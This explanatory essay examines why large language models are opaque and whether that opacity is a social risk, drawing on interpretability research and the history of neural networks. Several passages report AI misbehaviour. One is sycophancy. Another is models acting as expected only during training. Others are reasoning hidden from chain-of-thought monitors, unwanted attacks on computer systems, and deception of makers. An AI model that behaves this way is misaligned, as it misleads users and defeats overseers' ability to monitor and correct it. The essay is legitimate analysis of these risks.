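# The Opacity of Large Language Models as a Social Risk

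## What is known about how a language model works, and what is not?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and people use them to write, translate, program and answer questions. The models do much of this well, but nobody wrote the procedures they follow. A training process produced those procedures by adjusting billions of numbers, and the people who designed the process cannot fully explain the result. Researchers call this opacity. They disagree about whether it endangers society in its own right or mainly makes other dangers harder to see. Following that disagreement requires knowing fairly precisely what the makers do and don't understand about their models.

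### From a text to the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed list that usually has between fifty thousand and a few hundred thousand entries. "Unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The program then looks up a row of several thousand numbers for each token, and every later step is arithmetic.

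The arithmetic runs through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer contains thousands of artificial neurons, which are loosely modelled on nerve cells. A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. For example, if the numbers 2 and 3 reach a neuron whose weights for them are 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. If the rule is to replace anything below zero with zero, the neuron passes on 0. If the second weight were 0.5 instead, it would pass on 2.5. Another part of each layer, called attention, mixes in numbers from earlier tokens, so that the calculation at the word "it" can draw on the noun that "it" stands for. After the last layer, the program has a score for every token on its list. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

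A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. They stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, and they change with the text.

Training begins with random weights. The network receives a stretch of human-written text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", giving "Paris" a probability of 0.1 results in a penalty of about 2.3, while a probability of 0.9 results in a penalty of about 0.1. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and adjusts every weight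 slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

A model trained only to predict text is good at continuing it but not yet much use as an assistant. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, notes that such a model tends to continue an instruction instead of following it. So developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the weights until the outputs resemble good answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning, they strengthen or weaken behaviours according to which answers human testers prefer or, for tasks like mathematics and code, according to automatic checks. Throughout this process, no one specifies the steps the model should take to reach an answer.

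### What the makers know

A language model's makers know its architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers and the rule that each neuron applies. They also know the training procedure and can record every arithmetic operation that the finished model performs. Researchers have found regular trends, called scaling laws, that link a model's average accuracy at predicting text to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Makers can use these trends to forecast that accuracy before they build a model. Bowman reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this for GPT-4 using small models that together took about 0.1 percent of GPT-4's resources.

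The forecast did not cover what GPT-4 would be able to do. Average accuracy at predicting text is a coarse measure, and specific skills have often appeared unexpectedly. OpenAI seems to have discovered only after training GPT-3, an earlier model, that it could learn a new task from a few examples in a single interaction. People found out that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning only months after the public had begun to use it. Bowman compares paying for a larger model to "buying a mystery box".

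GPT-3 also shows that the unknown part of a language model lies in its trained weights. Its design was nearly the same as that of the original GPT, which could label short texts but generally could not write a coherent one. GPT-3 had far more weights, and its training used far more data and roughly 20,000 times as much computation. Most of what made it useful must therefore lie in the values of its weights, which were set by training rather than chosen by anyone.

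A language model with 100 billion weights uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 200 billion operations in total. Anyone with the weights and the input can replay all of these operations, but a person reading one per second without sleep would need over 6,300 years for a single token and 1.9 million years for an answer of 300 tokens. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the number of operations but still leaves far too many for a person to read.

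Even a reader who had time to follow every calculation could not say why the model gave this answer and not another. She would know that a certain activation in layer 41 came to 0.37 because certain other activations had certain values, and so on for every number down to the last probability. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same difficulty with a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule would leave us with "a mountain of computer tape", and we would have no idea how to find turbulence or temperature in it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) argues that one could write out an entire language model as a single gigantic mathematical function, but that this description would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context.

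Researchers lack an account, in terms people can follow, of the internal steps by which a language model turns an input into an output. According to Millière and Buckner, explaining such a mechanism means identifying the parts, how they act on one another, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. One can see how a mechanical clock works by opening the case, but seeing all the parts is not always enough. The independent researcher James Henry points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. Language models have a great deal of what one may call unexplained functionality, which is when a system reliably does something and no one can say by what mechanism.

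### Four questions inside "how does it work?"

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. A woman writes at length about a prescription and mentions at the end that her chest feels tight. The model marks the message as routine. A doctor who asks how that happened might want to know any of these things:

1. Why did this message come out as routine? An answer would name the words and the internal steps that made the difference, such that changing them would have changed the label.
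2. What general procedure does the model use to sort messages? It may weigh symptoms. It may go by the topic of the opening lines, which for most messages gives the same result.
3. Why did training produce that procedure, when others would have fitted the training data about as well?
4. What will the model do with messages unlike those it has met so far?

People often switch between these questions, and answering one can leave the others open. The doctor could delete the paragraph about the prescription, run the message again and see the label change to urgent. She would learn that the paragraph affected the label on this message, but not whether the model always relies on opening lines or whether prescriptions in particular cause it to mislabel messages.

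Test scores also don't establish how a model produces its answers. In a 2023 experiment discussed by Millière and Buckner, Kosinski gave GPT-3 the stories psychologists use to test whether a child understands that another person can hold a false belief. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman then made small changes to the stories that kept the need to reason about a false belief, and the model did significantly worse. GPT-3 is long out of date, but inferring a procedure from a score is just as unreliable with a newer model, because a system could score highly either by working out what the characters believe or by matching the story to similar stories in its training text.

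The question about training is perhaps the easiest to answer roughly. Bowman describes a behavior called sycophancy, in which a model answers subjective questions in a way that flatters the user's stated beliefs. This may well arise because the people who rate answers like to hear their own opinions, so training strengthens agreement. That explanation leaves open whether the model, when it agrees, computes a different answer and then discards it or never computes one at all.

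Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. GPT-4's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest, illustrate both. Solutions to some of the problems had apparently got into the training data, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the model did much worse on the other problems than its reported scores suggested.

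In the clinic, a new web form could be enough to cause a distribution shift. If the model goes by opening lines, it will pass any test made from messages in which patients put their main complaint first. If the clinic then introduces a form that asks about prescriptions before anything else, the same model will start to miss chest pain. To predict this, someone would have to know the model's procedure or happen to have tested that form. Bowman adds a worse version of the problem: more capable models are better at recognising the circumstances of their training, and so are more likely to learn to act as expected in exactly those circumstances and differently elsewhere.

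### Opacity and secrecy

The word "opaque" has been used loosely in these debates. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* separates three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company or a state may keep a system secret. The people looking at it may lack the expertise to read code or mathematics. Or the system may be so complex, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and education addresses lack of expertise. Complexity needs research, if it can be remedied. The philosopher Eric Schliesser observes in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* that opacity from complexity is a variant of an idea Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations.

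Humphreys defines epistemic opacity relative to a person and a time. A part of a process is epistemically relevant if it bears on whether someone can know the result to be right. The process is epistemically opaque to person X at time t if X is then ignorant of even one such part. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X, given the kind of being X is, could never know them all. A model is therefore opaque only to a particular person at a particular time. A clinic doctor and a researcher with access to the weights differ in what they can know about the same model, and the researcher may be able to know more next year.

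Whether a language model is essentially opaque to human beings depends on what counts as "relevant", a word Humphreys leaves flexible on purpose. A step in a proof may matter to one mathematician and be too trivial for another to mention. If every multiplication counts as relevant, the 6,300 years are enough to show that a large model will always be opaque to humans. If a much shorter description would capture what matters, the opacity is due to the present state of research and could end. Humphreys allows for this in simulations, writing that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations that computers now work through step by step. Nobody has shown whether an equally compact description of a whole language model exists.

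Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, asks whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in time to use what they learn. Neither users nor engineers can do this while a language model is running, and he doubts that they could always do it afterwards. This standard is stricter than Humphreys's and more useful for the clinic, because a doctor who has to answer the message this afternoon cannot use an explanation that takes a laboratory six months.

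The phrase "black box" can refer to a system that is secret or one that is technically opaque. A system is secret when its owner withholds the weights, the data or the records. It is technically opaque when people cannot explain its behaviour even with full access to its weights and activations.

Some of the opacity comes from secrecy. When a company offers a model only over the internet, customers can send it text and get text back, but they can't inspect the model itself. Henry says this limit is one of access, not of the technology. The company could remove it at any time by publishing the model. Bowman noted in 2023 that developers no longer generally disclosed how they trained their newest models.

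A language model can be technically opaque even when its weights are public. The Chinese company Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen3-32B for anyone to download, but they still need explaining. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that individual neurons are far easier to read than most of the field had believed. He estimates from preliminary audits that only about 2 to 4 percent of what he examined in Qwen3-32B is not yet understood. Even if he is right, a list of what single neurons respond to falls short of explaining how a great many of them together produce a particular answer, and compiling it took months of expert work on public data.

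### From 2023 to the end of 2026

Bowman, who worked at New York University and at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote in 2023 that, as of early that year, no technique could show in any satisfactory way what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. He took this to be a fairly widely shared view among the researchers building these models. He argued that because the models have hundreds of billions of connections between neurons, any attempt at a precise explanation was "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand".

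An explanation of a language model need not list its connections, just as an explanation of a clock need not list its atoms. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. Since 2023 researchers have found many recognisable patterns inside models and traced some of the steps between them, but they have not produced a full account of any leading model. In late 2025 Anthropic still said of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally" on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes such research.

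The same laboratory's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that over the past year the team had moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering, which neither team had finished, to problems on which it could measure progress.

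This research is urgent partly because an easier source of information may become less useful. Many models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Meanwhile, Claude and other systems have done things that their makers did not want, including attacks on real computer systems, and Anthropic has had to investigate why. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Even the company that trained the model and holds all of its weights needs a research team to work on that question.

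## Did earlier neural networks also work before anyone understood why?

For the most part, earlier neural networks also worked before anyone understood why. Engineers have used them this way since the 1950s, and language models are the latest case. Researchers explained one success within about a decade, but others have remained only partly explained for thirty or forty years. For batch normalisation, a method that speeds up training, most of the field accepted an explanation that later failed a direct test.

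### From the perceptron to backpropagation

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple patterns into two classes. It had a single layer of adjustable weights. Like a neuron in a language model, it added up its weighted inputs, and it output "yes" if the sum exceeded a threshold. After each mistake, a simple rule shifted the weights towards the right answer. By 1962, only four years later, mathematicians had proved that if any setting of the weights sorts the training examples correctly, the rule will reach one after a finite number of mistakes.

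Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert then worked out, in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, what such machines can't do. The best-known example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine should output "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The machine must output "no" when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must output "yes" when either input alone is 1, so a and b each exceed t, and a + b exceeds 2t. Since t isn't negative, a + b also exceeds t. The machine will therefore output "yes" when both inputs are 1, which is wrong, and no amount of training can fix this. Eleven years after Rosenblatt's paper, people knew what a perceptron could learn, that its training rule would work in those cases, and where it had to fail, a more complete account than they have had of any neural network in wide use since.

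A second layer of weights solves the problem of the two inputs, but in 1969 nobody had a good general way to train one. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised such a method, backpropagation, in 1986. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Developers still train language models this way.

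Researchers understood the calculus used to train neural networks, but they couldn't explain why it led to good results. The error of a network with several layers, plotted against its weights, is like a mountain landscape, and a program that only moves downhill could get stuck in a high valley. In practice it usually reached a low enough one, but nobody could prove that it would. Partly for this reason, mainstream machine learning researchers did not take neural networks seriously for nearly thirty years, from the 1980s to the 2010s, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Since 2018 mathematicians have proved that training succeeds in extremely wide networks under idealised conditions, but after forty years the question is still partly open for the networks people use.

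The universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and others began to prove in 1989, explain only part of why neural networks work. Roughly, they show that a network with one layer of neurons between input and output can come as close as one likes to any continuous function, if that layer is large enough. Pairs of neurons can make small bumps, and enough bumps of the right heights can trace any curve. The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also don't establish that a network that fits its training examples, as a lookup table could, will be right about anything else.

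### Networks that memorise noise

Statistical learning theory, the textbook account of generalisation, starts from how flexible a type of model is. A straight line can't pass through many scattered points, so if it fits a thousand points well, that is unlikely to be luck, and it will probably fit the next thousand. A curve that could pass through any thousand points would fit them whatever the pattern, so its fit is no reason to expect that it will fit the next thousand. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that, according to the theory's central theorem, only a type of model with limited flexibility comes with a general guarantee that its error on the training data will be close to its error on new data.

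Large neural networks often have many more weights than training examples, which suggests they should generalise badly. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces awareness of this problem to at least 1996. An obvious reply was that training might reach only a small part of what a network could represent, making the network less flexible than it looks.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that reply in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and ships, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random. A frog might now be labeled "ship", so the images no longer helped predict the labels. A network with about 1.6 million weights still got 100 percent of the training labels right, but it scored 9.78 percent on new images, about the same as guessing.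 With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 percent in training and scored 85.75 percent on new images. Fitting the random labels took only a little longer than fitting the true ones.

The network and the training method were the same in both runs, so the explanation for why the network generalised in only one of them has to involve the data as well. Zhang and colleagues also tested regularisation, the family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely. Using two of these techniques raised the score on new images from 85.75 to 89.05 percent, a useful gain but far too small for regularisation to be the main reason for success. They also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to reproduce any set of labels on n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, that is about 103,000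 weights, and the networks in the experiment had at least 1.2 million.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues gave part of an answer in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They made networks gradually larger and plotted the error on new data. The error first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict. It peaked when a network was just large enough to fit every training example. In one test on 10,000 handwritten digits, a simplified network with 10,000 units could not classify new digits at all. But past the peak the error fell again, typically below its earlier minimum, a pattern known as double descent.

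Their explanation is that a network at the peak has essentially one way to fit all the data, so training produces that fit however contorted it is. A larger network has many ways to fit the data, and a training method that favors small weights will find a smoother one. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves through ten points, increasing the network from 40 units to 4,000 reduced their measure of the overall size of the weights from about 695 to 159, and the curve became visibly smoother. They had built the preference for small weights into these simplified networks, and could only conjecture that training ordinary networks also favors small weights.

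Because of double descent, extra training data can make a network worse if it raises the number of examples to the point where the network can only just fit them. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows this even for very simple models, and notes that physicists had seen similar behaviour in 1995. But double descent is of limited help in understanding language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear when researchers scale them up.

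Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks that the whole puzzle is overstated. He argues that decades-old theory already covers it, provided one looks at how far a particular trained model can be compressed and not at how flexible its type is. One version of the theorem, leaving out some small terms, is:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √(C × 0.69 / 2n)

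Here C is the compressed size of the model in bits and n is the number of training examples. The inequality holds with high probability when the new data come from the same source as the training data. With 50,000 images, a model that compresses to 8,000 bits will have an error rate on new images at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. A model that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because the labels themselves can't be. For such a model the last term is greater than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee, which is correct for the network with random labels. Wilson notes that bounds of this kind now give meaningful guarantees even for language models with billions of weights.

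Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied with explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models, because a model's description can be short under one coding scheme and long under another. They know of no theorem linking the simplicity of a single model, as such, to good generalisation. Wilson's inequality doesn't really remove this difficulty. It holds for any coding scheme fixed in advance, but it doesn't explain why training should end at models with short descriptions under a convenient scheme, or why such models suit photographs of frogs. Wilson says he is not arguing that deep learning is fully understood.

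After thirty years the gap is narrower but still there. Zhang and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. Researchers can now certify some networks after training them. The certificate covers only new data of the same kind as the training data, so it would not have helped the clinic whose new web form changed the order in which patients described their symptoms.

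### The wrong reason for a method that worked

In 2015, training a deep network was slow and unreliable. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a method that made it much easier. Training programs handle examples in small batches, and the method adjusts each neuron's values within a batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If a neuron gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four examples, these become roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The network then scales and shifts the results by two learned amounts. With this method, one leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

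Ioffe and Szegedy, both at Google, also proposed a reason. During training, each layer adapts to the numbers it receives from the layers below, but those numbers keep shifting because the lower layers are changing too. They called this internal covariate shift, and argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it. Within three years most deep networks used the method, and this had become the standard explanation for why it worked.

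Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by making the layer inputs unstable again. They trained an image network with batch normalisation and added random noise to the normalised values, with an average and spread that changed at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a plain network without batch normalisation, so if the standard explanation were right, the noisy network should have trained badly. It trained almost as well as a network with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the plain one. When they added the same amount of noise to the plain network, it didn't train at all.

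The average and spread of a layer's inputs may be the wrong thing to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also compared the adjustment a layer needs before the earlier layers change with the one it needs afterwards. Batch normalisation often made this difference larger. They suggest that the method helps by making the error change more smoothly as the network is adjusted. The direction that reduces the error then stays accurate over a longer distance, so the training program can safely take bigger steps.

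That explanation has better support than the old one, but it isn't complete. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) cautions that a thorough conclusion about the landscape would require examining its curvature in every direction. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) argues that the definition of internal covariate shift is too vague to refute easily. Santurkar and colleagues refuted two precise versions of it, but a defender could propose a third.

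None of this mattered to people who used batch normalisation, since their networks were exactly as accurate after 2018 as before. That is reassuring, but it also means that three years of success across thousands of projects had provided almost no evidence for the accepted explanation. Testing the explanation required an experiment designed to examine it separately from whether the method worked.

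### Images that fool a network but not a person

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, written two years before the work on batch normalisation, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported a strange weakness. They took photographs that a network classified correctly and used calculus to find the small pixel changes that would most increase its error. The changes were hardly visible, but they made the network misclassify the pictures. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The same altered pictures could also fool a different network trained on different photographs, so the weakness was not an accident of one training run. The networks' scores on ordinary test images had not revealed it.

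Over the next few years, researchers blamed overfitting, the huge number of possible images, and the way small effects add up across many pixels. The most widely accepted explanation came six years after the discovery. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that really do help predict the label but that people can't see and a tiny change can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over such patterns.

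In their main experiment, they took each training image, such as a dog, altered it very slightly so that an existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. If the adversarial changes were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10 it got 63.3 percent right when they chose the false labels at random, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In a harder version, they altered and relabelled every dog as the same wrong class, so that learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers on the test. The network still got 43.7 percent right. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about what is in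 a picture. Separate networks trained on similar pictures pick up similar patterns, which also explains why adversarial examples work across networks.

This explanation doesn't account for all adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) designed adversarial images to fool one network but not others trained the same way. Small random rotations, crops and colour changes restored the correct answer for about 86 percent of these images. Ordinary adversarial images still fooled the network about 95 percent of the time after the same changes. Some adversarial examples thus seem to be blind spots of a single network after all. Thirteen years on, theorists are still working out how general the weakness is, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

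### Alchemy and the steam engine

In December 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, as the field's main conference was then called, and told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy." He complained that researchers relied on tricks they couldn't explain, such as batch normalisation. He did not deny that the methods worked, and alchemists had made useful discoveries too. Yann LeCun of Facebook soon objected, the technology news site Synced (2017) reported. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* reports that Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but that AI had become too important to society for such slapdash development. He and several colleagues later proposed remedies, such as removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter.

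LeCun, who had helped to develop neural networks when they were out of fashion, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he writes that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, and his examples include the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane and the computer. He adds that researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years because they had no guarantees, despite plenty of evidence that they worked. He compares demanding theory first to looking for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there.

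LeCun is right about the order in the case of the steam engine, which came more than a century before the theory that explained it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and James Watt patented his much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson developed thermodynamics into a sound theory only around 1850.

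But steam engineers already understood much of how their engines worked. Newcomen's engine used the weight of the atmosphere, which experimenters had demonstrated in the previous century. Watt measured how much steam a model engine wasted and discussed the physics of heat with the chemist Joseph Black. Anyone who watched an engine could follow the mechanism: steam filled the cylinder, cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down. Carnot later added a theory of how efficient any such engine could be. Before him, engineers knew the mechanism but had no general theory. Language models have neither a known mechanism nor a general theory, so LeCun's precedent is weaker than it first appears.

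Steam engines also caused harm during the century of use. High-pressure boilers spread after 1800 and often exploded. In 1865, when thermodynamics was already well established, an explosion on the American steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. Pressure tests, inspections and construction rules did more to reduce the danger than Carnot's theory. That counts somewhat against Rahimi as well, since people made boilers safer without waiting for a complete science. They could do this because they knew which failure they were trying to prevent.

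Cryptography is a less comfortable precedent. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. Many old ciphers seemed to work well until a skilled opponent studied them, because ordinary use does not reveal whether a cipher can resist attack. Similarly, a neural network can do well for years on the inputs it happens to receive and still fail at once on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it.

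### How language models differ

The gaps in researchers' understanding of earlier neural networks also apply to language models. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory to emerge and cite the steam engine as a hopeful precedent, but they call present understanding "primitive" and think the mysteries are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago. The biggest change has been in how people use the networks.

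By the late 1990s, a system built on LeCun's networks was reading an estimated tenth or more of the cheques written in the United States. Nobody could fully explain how it recognised a handwritten 7. But it did only the task it had been trained on, and every cheque had a right answer that a clerk could look up. A bank could therefore count the mistakes in a sample and decide whether they were acceptable.

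A language model trains mostly on predicting text, and people then use it to summarise contracts, explain test results or plan a journey. Further training makes it better at such requests but can't include all of them. A test on contracts is weak evidence of how well the model plans journeys. Earlier networks that read cheques were tested on the same task they were used for, so the results were good evidence of how well they would do it.

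Language models also lack a complete specification to test against. A clerk can settle whether the amount on a cheque is $70, but nobody can list in advance everything that would make an answer to a worried patient good or bad. Testers have to pick examples and hope they have thought of the important ones.

Many language models now also act as agents, carrying out a series of steps such as running programs, filling in forms and sending messages. AlphaGo, a system based on neural networks that beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, also chose its own actions, but the rules of Go fixed which moves it could make, and the worst it could do was lose. An agent with access to a company's computers has no such fixed set of moves, and some mistakes take effect before anyone reads about them.

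Finally, more than a billion people use AI, many of them through a handful of models. Szegedy and colleagues found that separate networks can share a weakness. Everyone who uses the same model is exposed to all of its weaknesses, so one unexplained fault can appear in many places at once.

### Predictable averages, unpredictable abilities

Unlike Rosenblatt, developers of language models can use scaling laws to forecast a model's average accuracy at predicting text, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a model's average penalty for prediction errors in training falls as a power of its size. With enough data and computation, ten times as many weights reduce the penalty by about 16 percent. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase the amount of training text in step with the number of weights,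 but the penalty still fell in a regular way as models grew.

A model's average penalty can fall smoothly whether or not the model gains a particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult sum. If the model's probability for the right answer at those tokens rises from 1 percent to 99 percent, it has learned to do the sums, but its average penalty, which might be about 2, falls by less than 0.0005. Nobody could detect the new skill from the average or use the average to predict it.

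Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and the trend among the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did much better.

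Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring. If a five-token answer earns a mark only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. At 70 percent per token it scores 17 percent, and at 90 percent it scores 59 percent. Steady progress on tokens therefore looks like a sudden leap in marks. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, several of the leaps became smooth curves. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough measure.

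This is a good explanation of many of the curves, but it doesn't solve the problem. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers has no use for an answer with four correct digits out of five, so the harsh measure is often the one that matters. Later work has found sharp changes that remain under a gentler measure. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by average penalty instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the penalty fell below a certain value and then improved, even when they scored it on a continuous scale. In another study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong options as well as the right one.

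Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks this argument about measures misses the deeper point. He sees language models as complex systems like the weather, whose overall behaviour nobody can derive from the parts. As evidence he cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth altered the trained network as much as starting again from new random weights. The sensitivity is real, but it doesn't show that abilities are unpredictable. Crawford and colleagues note that, for many designs, networks with different random starting weights end up dividing their inputs in very similar ways. Training can be chaotic even if the resulting behaviour is fairly stable, much as a forecaster can't predict the weather on a given day next July but can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

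For someone deciding whether to train a larger model, the dispute matters less than it may seem. Even if every ability improves smoothly on some measure, people can forecast an ability only if someone has thought of it, found that measure and tested smaller models on it. GPT-3 was already in public use when people discovered that it benefited from writing out its reasoning.

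## Why might it be dangerous to depend on something no one can explain?

Depending on something no one can explain might be dangerous because people can't predict when it will fail, learn less from each failure, and may all suffer the same failure at once. The argument for each claim is serious but has a weak step. How much the arguments prove also depends on what it means to call opacity a risk.

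### Hazard, exposure and risk

Disaster researchers distinguish between hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference guide, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can reach them, so a flood on an empty plain is a hazard without exposure. Vulnerability is whatever makes those people and assets easier to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

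The hazard in the clinic that sorts its messages with a language model is that the model will mark an urgent message as routine. Suppose it does so for one urgent message in 500, the clinic receives 1,000 urgent messages a year, and one in ten of the delayed patients is seriously harmed. The expected harm is then 0.2 cases a year, or one every five years. If 1,000 such clinics use the same model, the hazard is the same, but the exposure is a thousand times greater and the expected harm is 200 cases a year.

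Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and the model misfiles one in 500. An estimate of the harm from those errors leaves out whether anyone knows how the model chooses its labels. Not knowing could itself be a risk in three ways. It could harm people directly, since a patient who can't find out why the clinic put her at the back of the queue may have lost something even if the label was correct. It could also be what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a risk factor, a condition that makes other harms more likely or more severe. If nobody knows why the model misfiles messages, nobody can repair it properly, and the rate stays at one in 500. Finally, it could make any estimate of risk unreliable, because the one-in-500 figure came from past messages and may not apply to future ones.

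When an estimate of risk is unreliable, the true risk may be high or low. If the true rate is one in 50, the clinic should expect two serious cases a year. If it is one in 50,000, the clinic should expect one every 500 years. A clinic that can't tell which rate is right may abandon a useful tool as easily as keep a dangerous one.

### Behaviour that no one can rule out

The best-known argument comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, reasons roughly as follows:

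1. Nobody can say, at a precise level, why a language model makes the choices it does.
2. Without knowing this, developers can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.
3. Language models will soon be central to the economy and to national security, and will act with a great deal of autonomy.
4. Society will therefore depend on systems whose harmful behaviour no one can rule out.

Amodei applies this argument both to models that act against their makers' intentions and to people who misuse them. A company can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but people can trick it into answering in a huge number of ways, and the company can discover each one only by trying it. Questioning the model doesn't solve the problem if the worry is that it deceives people. Amodei compares this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

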